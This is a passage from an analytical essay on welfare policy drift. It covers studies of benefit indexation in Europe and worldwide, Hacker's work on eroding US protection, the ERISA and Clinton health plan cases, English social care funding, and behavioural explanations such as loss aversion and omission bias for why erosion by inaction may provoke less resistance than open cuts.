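These cases were all chosen because something in them is frozen, so they can't show how common erosion is. Paulus and colleagues come closer to showing that in their study of taxes and benefits together in Belgium, Bulgaria, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Italy and the United Kingdom from 2001 to 2011. They measured what happened to the amounts governments actually set, whereas earlier researchers had mostly asked what would happen if governments left amounts alone.

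The researchers used EUROMOD, a computer model that applies a country's tax and benefit rules to survey data on real households and calculates what each household has left to spend. They kept the households and their earnings as they were in 2007 and swapped in the rules from 2001 or 2011, so any difference in the results came from policy rather than from changes such as ageing or unemployment.

They then separated structural changes, such as a new benefit or a different tax rate, from changes in amounts. In its basic form, their "indexation effect" is

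I[d₁(p₁, y)] − I[d₁(αp₀, y)]

Here d₁ is the later structure of taxes and benefits, p₁ the later amounts, p₀ the earlier amounts, y the households, and I an outcome such as average income or the poverty rate. The factor α raises the earlier amounts in line with either prices or average market incomes. If a benefit started at 100 and prices then rose by 25 per cent, the benchmark is 125. A government that now pays 130 is 5 above the benchmark, and one that still pays 100 is 25 below it. The calculation is the same whether the increase was automatic or politicians voted for it.

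The table shows the effects on average household disposable income over the decade.

| Country | Rise in prices | Effect of changes in amounts, against prices | Effect of changes in amounts, against market incomes | Effect of structural changes (price benchmark) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 25% | +1.4% | +1.7% | +2.9% |
| Bulgaria | 73% | +10.3% | +1.0% | 0.0% |
| Estonia | 49% | +9.3% | +1.2% | +2.2% |
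| Greece | 39% | +6.7% | +5.5% | −16.5% |
| Hungary | 65% | +12.7% | +7.8% | +1.7% |
| Italy | 25% | −1.7% | −0.2% | −4.5% |
| United Kingdom | 23% | +3.0% | +1.1% | −3.6% |

Six of the seven governments raised their amounts by more than prices rose, and by slightly more than market incomes rose. Italy fell slightly behind. In Estonia, relative poverty was 7.5 percentage points lower than if the government had only matched inflation. The law in Estonia, Bulgaria, Greece and Hungary required automatic increases only for public pensions, so politicians must have chosen at least some of the other increases.

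Greece fits least well with the expectation that governments prefer quiet erosion. Structural changes to taxes and benefits lowered average household income there by 16.5 per cent, mostly after the financial crisis, while changes in amounts raised it. Paulus and colleagues concluded that governments short of money had openly redesigned their systems rather than relying on inflation.

This is good evidence that welfare states do not erode everywhere by default, but it covers whole systems, not individual benefits. The gains came mainly from pensions and other benefits, and a large pension increase can hide a small benefit that nobody has updated for years. EUROMOD couldn't simulate most pensions, contributory benefits and disability benefits, so the researchers counted nearly all changes in those as changes in amounts. The results were similar when they counted changes in the non-pension benefits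 as structural instead.

The loss also depends on the period studied. Between 2001 and 2007, British amounts fell behind incomes, which were growing well, and this lowered average household income by 1.9 per cent against the income benchmark. The amounts caught up after 2007 because market incomes grew more slowly. The study ends a decade before the inflation of the early 2020s, which tested governments much harder than the years it covers.

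### Cash transfers around the world

The broadest evidence for poorer countries comes from *Keep the Pace*, a World Bank survey by Gentilini, Iyengar and colleagues (2024). It covers 158 countries and 232 programmes that pay cash without requiring earlier contributions, including pensions for poor elderly people, payments to families and wages on public works schemes.

Governments had adjusted the amounts in 183 of the programmes, or 79 per cent. They did so ad hoc in 124 of these and by an automatic rule in 59. Another 26 programmes had never adjusted their payments, and the researchers found no information on the remaining 23. Only four of the automatic programmes were in low-income or lower-middle-income countries. This is unfortunate, because poor households spend a larger share of their money on food, and food prices can rise fast. In Argentina they were rising at an annual rate of 293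 per cent around mid-2024.

The figure of 79 per cent is less reassuring than it sounds, because a programme counts as adjusted if its payments have changed, even if they have not come close to keeping up. Brazil's Bolsa Família, a large programme for poor families, is in the ad hoc group. The government raised its payments seven times between 2003 and 2020, and the amount for a family of four in extreme poverty roughly doubled. Despite these increases, by 2021 the payment had fallen about a third behind food prices and 60 per cent behind the minimum wage.

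India's rural employment guarantee pays people for public works and ties their wages to a price index for farm labourers. Gentilini and colleagues estimated that, without that link, the average wage would have lost 37.9 per cent of its purchasing power in the ten years to 2023–24. Iran's government, by contrast, did not update a cash transfer it had set in 2011, and inflation wiped out nearly all of its purchasing power.

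Complete freezes were uncommon in the survey, at about one programme in nine, and a few of those were short pilot projects that nobody would expect to be updated. Partial erosion is probably much more common, but its frequency can't be measured by counting adjustments. That would require comparing every programme's payments with local prices, as the researchers did for Brazil.

### When the risk falls outside the rule

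All of these calculations start from a sum of money somebody is entitled to. They leave out people who face a risk that no programme covers, or who have lost protection they had through an employer. Hacker's argument about the United States rests mostly on losses of this kind.

Employer health coverage fell by 12 percentage points overall between 1979 and 1998. It fell further among the lowest-paid fifth of workers, where Hacker reports that the share with insurance from their own employer dropped from almost 42 per cent to just over 26 per cent. By the early 2000s about 43 million Americans went the whole year without insurance, and almost nine in ten of the uninsured lived in a family with at least one worker. Medical costs had risen much faster than typical wages, and the law let employers respond by dropping coverage.

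Public programmes made up for only some of this. Congress extended Medicaid, the programme for poor people, to more families in the 1980s and created a new scheme for children in 1997. Attempts to dismantle Medicare, the programme for the elderly, all failed, and it kept its basic structure. But it clearly came to protect people less, since its beneficiaries ended up spending a larger share of their income on medical care than elderly people had when the programme began.

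Workers also lost protection as employers replaced guaranteed pensions with investment accounts, which leave the worker to bear the loss if the market falls or the money runs out. Between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s, the value of employers' pension benefits to current workers fell in every income group, and fastest for the lowest-paid. Hacker counts most of the shift to investment accounts as conversion, so not all of the lost protection in his article is evidence of drift.

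Hacker also pointed to inequality. Between 1979 and 2000, after taxes, benefits and inflation, the income of the top 1 per cent of households rose by 201 per cent, while that of the bottom fifth rose by 8.7 per cent. On their own, these figures show only that the economy was producing more unequal incomes. A more relevant comparison is how much governments reduced that inequality. Across twelve other rich countries, taxes and benefits reduced inequality by about 10 per cent more at the end of the period studied than at the start. In the United States, they reduced it by slightly less in 1997 than in 1986, although there was more inequality to reduce.

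This fits drift well, because the response did not grow with the problem. But Hacker recognised that figures on redistribution, which compare rich and poor people in a given year, can't show how well a family is protected when its own income suddenly drops. He needed evidence on how families' incomes changed over time.

### Did family incomes become less stable?

Hacker and Nigar Nargis of the University of Dhaka measured how much each family's income varied over the years, using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed the same American families since 1968. After adjusting for family size and general income growth, they found that this variance more than doubled between 1974 and 1998. At its peak in the mid-1990s, family income was about five times as unstable as in the early 1970s.

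Variance is an average of squared differences, so when it doubles, the typical swing in income grows by only about 41 per cent. Instability was five times its early level in the mid-1990s but a little over twice its 1974 level by 1998, so the measure must fluctuate a good deal, and the result depends heavily on which years a researcher compares.

Critics soon challenged the evidence. In *Jacob Hacker*, a sympathetic review of Hacker's book *The Great Risk Shift*, Farrell (2006) acknowledged that the economist Tyler Cowen had raised serious objections, including conflicts between Hacker's data and other sources. The survey itself was an obvious worry, because people misremember what they earned or refuse to answer, and statisticians who fill the gaps with estimates can create income swings that never happened.

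Administrative records avoid much of this problem because employers report earnings directly to the government. In *Estimates of Year-to-Year Volatility in Earnings and in Household Incomes from Administrative, Survey, and Matched Data*, Dahl, DeLeire and Schwabish (2011) compared three sources for 1985 to 2005: administrative earnings records, a household survey, and the same survey with people's answers about earnings replaced by the administrative records. Volatility was high in all three, but in the two that used administrative records it stayed roughly constant or declined slightly after the mid-1980s.

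Moffitt, Abowd, Bollinger and colleagues (2022) then tried to settle the matter in *Reconciling Trends in U.S. Male Earnings Volatility* by applying the same methods to three data series from surveys and three from administrative records. This larger group included researchers who had earlier reached opposite conclusions. They found little evidence of a significant trend in the volatility of men's earnings since the mid-1980s. The survey Hacker had used showed only a small increase. Moffitt himself had documented the earlier rise in men's wage instability that Hacker cited in 2004.

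These studies do not refute the whole claim, because most of them begin in the 1980s and Hacker's comparison started in the early 1970s. The surveys do show men's earnings becoming less stable in the 1970s and early 1980s, but *Earnings Inequality and Mobility in the United States* (Kopczuk, Saez and Song, 2010) casts doubt on even that. It used Social Security records that go back to 1937 and attributed virtually all of the growth in the spread of annual earnings since 1970 to lasting differences between workers rather than temporary swings.

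Family income can also move differently from men's earnings, because it changes when a couple separates or a second earner loses a job. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sichel (2012) used the same survey as Hacker and found, in *The Evolution of Household Income Volatility*, that typical swings in household income had grown by about 30 per cent between the early 1970s and the late 2000s. That is a rise of roughly 70 per cent in variance, which is well short of a fivefold increase but not so far from a doubling. The estimate still depends on survey answers, and Dahl and colleagues found no such rise in the volatility of household incomes after 1985 once they used administrative earnings.

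It is therefore plausible that American household incomes became modestly less stable, mostly before the mid-1980s, but they don't appear to have kept getting less stable through the 1990s. The evidence on lost insurance is much firmer, and Hacker's argument doesn't require volatility to have risen after the mid-1980s. A worker in 1998 may have been no more likely to have a bad year than a worker in 1985, but if her employer had stopped offering health insurance in the meantime, a serious illness would cost her family far more.

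## Is drift a strategy or an accident?

Employers who dropped their workers' health insurance were mostly trying to save money. It is less clear why Congress did not replace the lost protection. Hacker interprets much of the inaction as deliberate, with opponents of a larger welfare state blocking updates so that protection would shrink. Another interpretation is that legislators were deadlocked, busy or unaware of the problem, and protection shrank without anyone deciding that it should. The difference matters to campaigners because they can alert legislators who have overlooked a benefit, but must outvote those who want it to shrink.

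### Power over what gets decided

Hacker borrowed part of his argument from the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz. In 1962 they criticised the pluralists, researchers who judged who had power by watching who won when officials made decisions. Bachrach and Baratz argued that power has a "second face", because a group can also win by keeping an issue from reaching a decision.

Hacker thought scholars of retrenchment had repeated the pluralists' mistake by counting only enacted cuts. Since the late 1970s, American conservatives had been trying both to cut existing programmes and to prevent new programmes or updates to old ones.

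Hacker used the term "second face" broadly, for defeating a bill in public as well as for keeping an issue off the agenda. An issue that never comes up may leave no record, but anyone can look up a veto. Family leave was blocked in public. Opponents spent more than a decade whittling down the bill, and President George H. W. Bush vetoed it twice, before Congress passed a leave law in 1993.

### How employers kept an exemption

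The fight over ERISA was much less visible. This 1974 pension law exempted health plans that employers financed themselves ("self-insured" plans) from state regulation. Before then, only the states regulated private health insurance, and most employers bought coverage from outside insurers, which pooled the medical risks of many workplaces.

Suppose two firms, each with 500 workers, buy cover from the same insurer. The first firm's workers are young and cost $2,000 a year each, while the second firm's cost $4,000. If the insurer puts everyone in one pool, it has to charge about $3,000 per worker. If the first firm leaves and pays its own claims, it saves $1,000 per worker, and the premium for the second firm rises to $4,000.

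Small employers could not safely do the same, because a few serious illnesses can ruin a small plan. The insurers that still served them had more reason to screen out expensive customers, so people who were chronically ill or close to retirement found it harder to get cover.

In 1976, large employers founded a lobby, the ERISA Industry Committee, which campaigned to preserve and strengthen the exemption. Some unions that helped run self-insured plans also defended it. Hacker attributes their success to the employers' lobbying strength, the complexity of the subject and the difficulty of changing American law.

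This history includes both an accident and a strategy. Hardly anyone noticed the clause in 1974, so employers as a group probably did not plan its effects. They organised to defend it once they were benefiting from it. *Evolutionary approaches to the concept of drift in policy studies* argues for using "drift" to mean only the unintended change in a policy's effects, and for treating what people do once they notice the change as a separate question. Some people may benefit from drift without having caused it, and it is much easier to find out who gains from an outdated rule than to show that they kept it outdated. For ERISA, the employers' lobbying is evidence that they helped keep the rule outdated.

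### The defeat of Clinton's health plan

The Clinton administration presented its 1993 health plan as a repair to insurance coverage. In its report, it said that coverage had widened from the 1940s to the 1970s, and that the number of uninsured people had risen steadily since the 1980s. Conservatives, employers, insurers and private medical interests opposed the plan, and many of them stood to lose directly from it.

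The conservative strategist William Kristol was also thinking about later elections. He warned that the plan would "relegitimize middle-class dependence" on government for security and revive the Democrats' reputation as protectors of the middle class. He worried about policy feedback, in which a new health entitlement might win the kind of loyal supporters who had made Social Security so hard to cut. This is good evidence of deliberate blocking, because an influential opponent explained why he wanted the update to fail.

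Public fear, as well as lobbying, contributed to the defeat. Hacker reports that many Americans worried reform would endanger the private insurance they already had. The same kind of fear had protected public programmes from conservative cuts. He leaves open whether the reformers ran a poor campaign or never had a chance.

Policy & Politics' *Analysing policy change*, an article on research by Béland and Waddan, describes the puzzle of why Clinton failed to reform health insurance, which should have suited his party, but succeeded in 1996 with a welfare reform well to the right of usual Democratic policy. Béland and Waddan stress institutional barriers to change, but Congress had much the same veto points both times. Who controlled them also mattered, since Republicans had won Congress in 1994 and wanted a welfare bill.

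Hacker thought blocking works best where private benefits are people's main protection. In health care, employers could withdraw cover on their own, so opponents of public insurance only had to keep the government out. Pensions were different because Social Security came first and employers' plans topped it up. Conservatives who wanted a more private system had to pass new laws to subsidise individual accounts. American history fits this pattern, though two policy fields in one country are weak evidence for it.

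### Neglect without a plan

Mettler (2016), in *The Policyscape and the Challenges of Contemporary Politics to Policy Maintenance*, puts more weight on neglect. She argues that laws need upkeep because they have unintended consequences and affect one another in ways lawmakers could not foresee. In the early 1990s, Republicans and Democrats still cooperated on reforms in many areas. Since then, polarisation and other changes have left many policies without upkeep for long periods, and Congress has often missed its own deadlines for renewing them.

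Mettler looked at the policies connected with Americans' top 20 political priorities and found that more than half were overdue for maintenance. She called this overview cursory. Even a thorough count of neglected laws would not show whether anyone wanted the neglect.

Galvin and Hacker accepted much of this, writing that drift "does not require active blocking." An update may have too few supporters to pass Congress, or its supporters may decide to work on other laws instead.

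Other scholars still include intent in the definition. *Dealing with drift* (Needham and Hall, 2022) reports broad agreement that the lack of change must be deliberate. *Policy drift and its reversal* (Shpaizman, 2017) examines when politicians who favour drift give it up. A definition that requires intent is useful for studying strategy, but it can't be used to measure how much drift is strategic, because it excludes accidental drift. It seems better to define drift by what happens to the policy and then look for evidence of intent.

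Blocking is also hard to distinguish from gridlock, since gridlock consists of people's votes. A senator who blocks a large bill over a clause on abortion may also stop an increase in a disability benefit without having any opinion about the benefit. The benefit then erodes as a side effect of a deliberate decision about something else.

### What would prove a case?

Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, complained that researchers had no clear indicators for telling drift, conversion and layering apart. They proposed some and checked them against existing studies of political economy. One clue is how a rule is worded. Hackett cites their finding that rules in plain language, which are hard to reinterpret, tend to change through drift. A fixed dollar amount is an example, while a phrase like "in restraint of trade" leaves more room for conversion.

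*Evolutionary approaches to the concept of drift in policy studies* quotes a demanding test that Hacker and Pierson set in 2010. A researcher has to show that social or economic change altered a policy's effects, that an alternative on the political agenda would have reversed this, and that the alternative failed because of powerful organised interests or politicians who could veto it.

To their own requirement of a missed update, Waddan and colleagues add three checks:

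- **Outcomes elsewhere.** If protection fell just as fast in places that did update their rules, the missing update probably wasn't the cause.
- **Implementation.** A reform meant to correct drift may pass and then do little or nothing in practice.
- **The period studied.** A study of the minimum wage that ends just before an increase will find more erosion than one that ends just after it.

The table separates the evidence that a policy drifted from the evidence about why nobody updated it.

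| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy drifted | Its effects changed with its context, and policymakers did not adopt a workable update | Officials reinterpreted the rule, or nobody had a workable update |
| Opponents blocked an update in order to let protection shrink | Vetoes, lobbying or private papers that reveal this aim | The update failed because of an unrelated dispute |
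| Legislators neglected the policy | They had no organised opposition and never took the subject up | Bills kept failing at the same stage |

The legislative record is hardest to interpret when it shows no proposals to update a policy. Legislators may have forgotten the policy, or its supporters may have kept quiet because they knew they would lose. The second possibility is close to what Bachrach and Baratz described, but from the outside it looks the same as neglect.

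Politicians also rarely announce that they want a popular programme to decay. Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, came close in 1995 when he said that traditional Medicare should "wither on the vine". Hacker called this unusually candid. But the remark is better evidence of Gingrich's aim than of drift, because his plan involved creating private competitors to Medicare, which is layering.

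Intent may be easier to infer when legislators freeze a sum of money than when they write categories into law. Hackett points out that inflation and population growth are fairly predictable in normal times, whereas few legislators could have foreseen what would happen to all those categories. But legislators can foresee that a benefit will shrink without wanting it to, and they can plausibly deny that they meant any harm.

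### Which purpose counts?

All of these tests depend on a baseline, the level of protection the policy should have kept, and people with different politics will choose different baselines. Hackett writes that "there is no neutral standard of policy modification." People may disagree about whether an unchanged rule is stable or outdated, and about whether a rule that legislators update often is responsive or arbitrary.

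It is sometimes easy to tell whether drift was a strategy or an accident. In 1864 Congress set a $10 limit on what lawyers could charge veterans for help with benefit claims, to protect Civil War veterans from greedy lawyers. As prices rose, the limit made it hard for veterans to get a lawyer at all, which defeated its purpose.

Limits on political donations are harder to judge. From 1976 to 2002 an individual could give a federal candidate no more than $1,000, and inflation reduced the real value of that limit by more than two-thirds. The limit therefore became stricter every year without a vote in Congress. Someone who thinks it was meant to stop rich donors buying influence could see this as stronger protection, while someone who thinks of donations as a form of speech could see it as a growing restriction on speech.

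Conservatives also complain about outdated rules, such as affirmative action quotas and civil rights laws that singled out particular places for federal supervision of their elections. But Hackett thinks drift tends to suit conservatives, because it erodes benefits and weakens enforcement.

A researcher can partly address this by stating the policy's purpose in advance, citing evidence for it, and checking whether the result changes under another reasonable purpose. These steps show readers how much the finding depends on the chosen purpose, though they don't settle what the purpose should be.

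### A contested case: paying for care in England

In Britain, the National Health Service treats people regardless of their wealth, but social care, such as help with washing and meals, is means-tested. People with assets above a limit (£23,250 in England in 2021) have to pay some or all of the cost, which for some is a very large sum. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each run their own system. Needham and Hall interviewed 65 people involved in social care policy across the four nations, studied 31 policy documents, and classed the slow progress of funding reform as drift.

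Workable alternatives were available. In 1999 a royal commission recommended free personal care, and Scotland introduced it for people over 65 in 2002. The rest of the United Kingdom rejected the idea as unaffordable. In 2011 a second commission proposed a cap on what anyone in England would have to pay, and Parliament put the cap into law in 2014. The government delayed and then abandoned it over worries about the cost to local councils. In 2021 the government announced a new cap of £86,000, to start in 2023. It later postponed this too, and the next government cancelled it in 2024.

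The case shows why Waddan and colleagues want researchers to check implementation and consider the period they study. A study ending in 2014 would have found that Parliament had updated the policy, and one ending in 2021 would have found a second update on its way, but neither cap ever limited anyone's bill.

The evidence that opponents blocked reform in order to let protection shrink is much weaker. Successive prime ministers promised to fix care funding. The main obstacle was money, and there is no obvious equivalent of the American employers who organised to protect their exemption. Ministers knew about the problem and chose to wait, so their inaction was deliberate in one sense, but being unwilling to pay for a better system is different from wanting the present one to decay. England would probably fail Hacker and Pierson's 2010 test, unless a government worried about its budget counts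 as a veto player.

The delays elsewhere look even less like a strategy. Northern Ireland's executive was suspended from 2002 to 2007 and again from 2017 to 2020, leaving no ministers to carry out a reform. Wales had planned to follow England towards a cap but put its plans on hold when England dropped its own. Needham and Hall found that governments justified delay by pointing to their neighbours.

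Needham and Hall also list six conditions that make drift more likely: high cost, no built-in renewal date, many veto players, party polarisation, uncertain results and crowded agendas. England had the most of these conditions and Scotland the fewest, which matches how far each got with reform. Several of them would cause delay even if nobody wanted the policy to erode. Four nations are too few to show which condition mattered most.

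It is also debatable whether English social care had any protection to lose. State social care dates back to a 1948 law and has always been means-tested. Judged by that law, the system still does roughly what Parliament designed it to do, although more people need it as the population ages. On this view, England failed to create a protection rather than let one erode. Needham and Hall judge the system against the wider post-war welfare state, and by that standard the country should have learned to share the risk of needing care long ago.

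## Why would a loss through inaction provoke less resistance than a cut?

Much of the writing on drift assumes that people object less when a benefit erodes than when it is openly cut. This would give politicians who want to spend less on a benefit good reason to let it erode. Only actual reforms and elections can show whether the assumption is true, but there are several explanations for why it might be, some much better supported than others.

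### What loss aversion predicts

The usual short explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Pierson made a similar point when he argued that politicians who cut programmes would focus on avoiding blame. But whether people see a change as a loss depends on the level they compare it with, which psychologists call the reference point. A pensioner who is used to 100 will see a pension of 95 as a loss, while one who expected 90 may see it as a gain.

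Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman put numbers on this in 1992. From people's choices between gambles, they estimated a "value function", which scores how good or bad a change feels:

- a gain of x scores x^0.88
- a loss of x scores −2.25 × x^0.88

The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion. The exponent of 0.88 means that each extra unit matters slightly less than the one before, so a loss of 20 feels less than twenty times as bad as a loss of 1.

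Suppose a government cuts a benefit by 20 all at once. The loss scores −2.25 × 20^0.88, or about −31. If the benefit instead falls by 1 a year for 20 years, and the recipient feels each fall separately, the total is 20 × −2.25, or −45. On this calculation, people should be angrier about the erosion than about the cut. The 2.25 multiplies both totals, so the difference between them is due to the exponent.

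Loss aversion therefore requires a further assumption to explain why drift provokes less resistance than a cut. People might measure losses from a benefit's nominal value, so that a frozen payment never feels like a loss. Their reference point might fall as the benefit loses value. Or they might not notice small losses.

### Judging money by its nominal value

The evidence is best for the nominal reference point. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) reports telephone surveys in which randomly chosen residents of Toronto and Vancouver judged whether firms in short invented stories had behaved fairly. In one story, a company is making a small profit during a recession and many people want to work there. Some respondents heard that the company cut pay by 7 per cent when there was no inflation, and others that it raised pay by 5 per cent when inflation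 was 12 per cent.

The workers lose 7 per cent of their purchasing power in the version with the pay cut and slightly more than 6 per cent in the version with the small raise. Yet 62 per cent of respondents thought the cut was unfair, compared with 22 per cent for the raise. The value function gives a similar result if people judge pay in nominal terms, with scores of about −12 for the cut and +4 for the raise. In real terms the scores would be about −12 and −11, and people would have little reason to judge the two companies so differently.

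Money illusion is the tendency to judge sums by their nominal rather than their real value. Shafir, Diamond and Tversky (1997), in *Money Illusion*, proposed that people often think about money in both nominal and real terms at once, and that their judgement tends to lean towards the nominal value. They surveyed people at Newark airport and in two New Jersey shopping malls, as well as students at Princeton. Mees and Franses (2011), in *Are Chinese Individuals prone to Money Illusion?*, repeated the survey in Beijing with economics students and employees of a technology company, and published both sets of answers side by side.

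One question compared two women who start similar jobs on the same salary. The first gets a 2 per cent raise after a year without inflation. The second gets a 5 per cent raise after a year of 4 per cent inflation, so her real raise is about 1 per cent. Different groups of respondents answered different versions of the question.

| Question | American sample | Beijing sample |
|---|---|---|
| Who is doing better in economic terms? | 71% chose the woman with the larger real raise | 82% |
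| Who is happier? | 64% chose the woman with the larger nominal raise | 61% |
| Who is more likely to leave for another job? | 65% chose the woman with the larger real raise | 65% |

Most respondents could do the arithmetic on inflation when the question pointed them towards it, but they still expected the woman with the bigger number on her payslip to be happier and less likely to leave her job. This suggests that explaining inflation may not be enough to make people feel a frozen benefit as a loss. However, the respondents were guessing about somebody else's feelings, and neither sample was representative of its country.

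More people got the arithmetic wrong in a question about three house sellers. One sold for 23 per cent more than he had paid, in a year when prices rose by 25 per cent. Another sold for 23 per cent less while prices fell by 25 per cent. In real terms the first lost slightly and the second gained slightly, but 48 per cent of the Americans thought the first had made the best deal, and only 37 per cent chose the second. The Beijing respondents did better, with 64 per cent choosing the second.

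Employers seem to act as though workers resist a pay cut more than a raise below inflation. According to *Do Emotions Improve Labor Market Outcomes?* (2005), firms frequently reduce real wages through such raises but seldom cut nominal wages. Inflation has also helped the United States government collect more tax. Until the 1980s it did not index income tax thresholds, so inflation pushed people into higher brackets and raised extra revenue "without anyone complaining very much", according to Brookings' *Money Illusion, the Chained CPI, and the Benefits of Inflation*. That is a commentator's impression rather than a measurement of public opinion.

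These findings apply only partly to drift. Kahneman and colleagues asked about a raise that was too small, whereas the $255 death benefit and the federal minimum wage got no raise at all. More people might have objected if the company had frozen pay during 12 per cent inflation. The surveys also measured opinions about private firms, and people can think something unfair without acting on it. Money illusion can only explain losses that inflation causes, so it doesn't apply to a worker whose employer stops offering health insurance or a family facing a risk that no programme covers.

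The surveys also suggest that some open cuts provoke less resistance than others. In another story, a company reduced wages by 10 per cent, and 61 per cent of respondents called it unfair. When a similar company stopped paying a 10 per cent annual bonus, only 20 per cent called it unfair, although the workers' total pay had been about average for the community in both cases. Respondents seem to have treated the bonus as an extra that the company could withdraw. A government might likewise face less resistance to cutting part of a benefit if it had called that part a bonus from the start.

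The reason for a cut also matters. Three-quarters of respondents thought it acceptable for a landlord whose costs had risen to raise the rent of a tenant on a fixed income, even though the tenant would have to move. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that people let a firm protect its usual profit at other people's expense, but object when it exploits its power to increase that profit. If people judge governments in the same way, an open cut during a budget crisis may provoke less anger than the same cut in good times.

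### Getting used to a lower level

Even someone who accounts for inflation may gradually forget what a benefit used to buy. Kahneman and colleagues argued that people accept existing terms as a reference point because those terms are normal, whether or not they are just. They cited psychological research suggesting that people eventually accept almost any situation that lasts, if only because they stop thinking of alternatives. Terms that first seemed unfair can become the standard by which people judge the next change.

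However, an eroding benefit is not exactly stable, since its real value keeps falling. Adaptation also helps the loss aversion explanation less than it first seems to, because the total of −45 already assumes that the recipient has adjusted to each small loss before the next one arrives. Otherwise, she would still compare her benefit with its original level and feel a single growing loss.

Adaptation helps explain the weaker resistance only if resistance depends on how aggrieved people are at one time, rather than on their total grievance over 20 years. That is plausible, because a protest needs many people to be angry at once. Suppose the benefit falls by 1 each year, and before each new fall the recipient's reference point closes a fixed share, a, of the gap between it and the current benefit. The gap she feels in year 20 is then [1 − (1 − a)^20] / a. Without adaptation, it is 20.

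| Share of the gap closed each year | Gap felt in year 20 | Score in year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | −31 |
| 10% | 8.8 | −15 |
| 50% | 2 | −4 |
| 100% | 1 | −2 |

A single cut of 20 scores −31 in its first year, before anyone has had time to adapt. Erosion never comes near that score if people adjust halfway to the current level each year. If they don't adapt at all, erosion eventually feels as bad as the cut, but two decades later.

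The explanation therefore depends heavily on how fast people adapt, which Kahneman and colleagues did not measure. Their account implies that adaptation can be quick, since they thought people normally take the most recent wage, price or rent as their reference unless the earlier terms were explicitly temporary. But the most recent wage is a nominal sum, so it is hard to tell from their surveys whether people forget an old standard of living or never kept track of it.

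### People who never had the old level

A programme also gains new recipients, who have no earlier benefit of their own to remember. Another of the Canadian surveys described a photocopying shop with one employee, who earns $9 an hour. Unemployment rises, and other shops start hiring reliable workers for $7. If the owner cuts the employee's wage to $7, 83 per cent of respondents call it unfair, but only 27 per cent do if the employee leaves and the owner hires a replacement at $7. Many respondents made a similar distinction between raising the rent for a sitting tenant and charging a new tenant more.

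Respondents could be lenient even when the same people lost money. In one story, a house painter pays two assistants $9 an hour, then switches to landscaping, where the usual wage is lower, and pays them $7. Only 37 per cent thought this was unfair. The assistants were now doing a different job, and most respondents did not think they were entitled to keep their old wage.

Recipients are less likely to notice a benefit eroding when they turn over quickly. If 5 per cent of them leave and are replaced each year, about 36 per cent of the original group will still be there after 20 years. If 20 per cent leave each year, only about 1 per cent will. The death benefit is an extreme case, because a family usually claims it once, after a worker's death, so hardly any recipient sees her own payment shrink. A pensioner may draw a pension for 25 years and has many chances to notice its value falling.

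The same reasoning would apply to jobs that an employer never fills, since no current worker loses a wage.

Respondents may have accepted the photocopying shop owner's lower wage partly because $7 was now the going rate. A new claimant of an eroded benefit has no going rate to compare it with, unless another country or a neighbouring state pays more. The survey also recorded what outsiders thought of the lower wage, not how the new worker felt about it. New claimants can learn from parents, unions or campaigners what a benefit once bought, just as new workers can find out what their colleagues earn.

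The arrival of new claimants also does not explain why inaction would provoke less resistance than a cut, because a legislature can vote openly to reduce a benefit only for future claimants. Drift reduces the benefit for current recipients as well, but slowly enough that many of them will have stopped receiving it before the loss becomes large.

### No vote and no date

Small losses might also go unnoticed. When inflation is 2 per cent a year, a monthly payment of $1,000 loses about $1.65 of purchasing power each month, which would be easy to miss among the ordinary changes in a household's bills. People do notice when food gets more expensive, but they may blame the shop or the government's economic policy without thinking about the rule that keeps their benefit frozen.

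This kind of inattention is different from money illusion. The Canadian and American researchers both told respondents the inflation rate, so the answers show how people judge an erosion they know about, not how often they overlook one.

Inattention reduces someone's anger, rather than postponing it, only if she never notices the loss. Suppose she takes stock every five years and discovers a loss of 5 each time. On the value function, four such losses total −37, which is worse than the −31 for a single cut of 20. If she notices nothing for 20 years and then discovers the entire loss, it scores −31, the same as the cut. Delay may be enough for a politician, though, who could be out of office by then.

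An open cut, like the one Congress made to the death benefit in 1981, is hard to ignore. Campaigners can lobby before the vote, and newspapers can report which legislators supported it. When a benefit erodes through inaction, there is no vote for them to lobby against or report on.

Galvin and Hacker argue that blocking an update suits politicians with unpopular aims because voters find it harder to notice than a cut and harder to trace to anyone. Voters can matter a lot in prominent cases, but usually only after activists and politicians have drawn attention to the problem and proposed an alternative. People may also recognise drift only when it is well advanced, and by then those who want to keep the old rule may have become too powerful to dislodge.

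Campaigners against drift also have to make what Galvin and Hacker call "contestable, often complex counterfactual claims". Someone whose benefit is cut can compare this month's payment with last month's, but someone harmed by drift has to compare her situation with one that never existed, in which legislators updated the policy. This is fairly easy when the benefit is a fixed sum, because a price index gives a rough estimate of the updated amount. It is much harder for an uninsured worker who blames the defeat of Clinton's health plan for her lack of coverage. She would have to argue that the plan could have passed in some form, and that it would have worked as intended and covered her.

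This argument is sensible, and Galvin and Hacker support their wider account of drift with case studies, but they do not test whether the absence of a vote itself reduces resistance. Such a test would have to compare losses of the same size and form that differ only in whether a legislature voted for them.

Campaigners can also create their own occasions. The current freeze of the federal minimum wage became the longest on record in June 2019, which gave supporters of an increase a date to publicise although the law did not change that month. Such a date is probably less useful than a vote, because it does not require legislators to take a side.

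### Harm by omission

People may also notice that a protection has shrunk and understand why, but still be less angry than they would be about a cut because nobody actively took it away. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge harm through inaction more mildly than the same harm through action.

Much of the early evidence came from questions about vaccines. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov (1994) describe an experiment in which people imagined that a flu epidemic would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. Most respondents would accept the vaccine only if it killed well under 9 in 10,000, and the reluctant ones would tolerate about 5 on average. They preferred a larger risk from doing nothing to a smaller one from acting. Critics replied that vaccination is too complicated and emotive to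 support a general conclusion about omissions.

Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron used simpler stories in 1991. In one, a club tennis player called John is about to meet the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, he is about to recommend it when Lendl orders it anyway, and John says nothing. Ten of the 33 respondents thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and none thought he behaved worse when he kept quiet. The other 23 saw no difference, which suggests the bias is far from universal.

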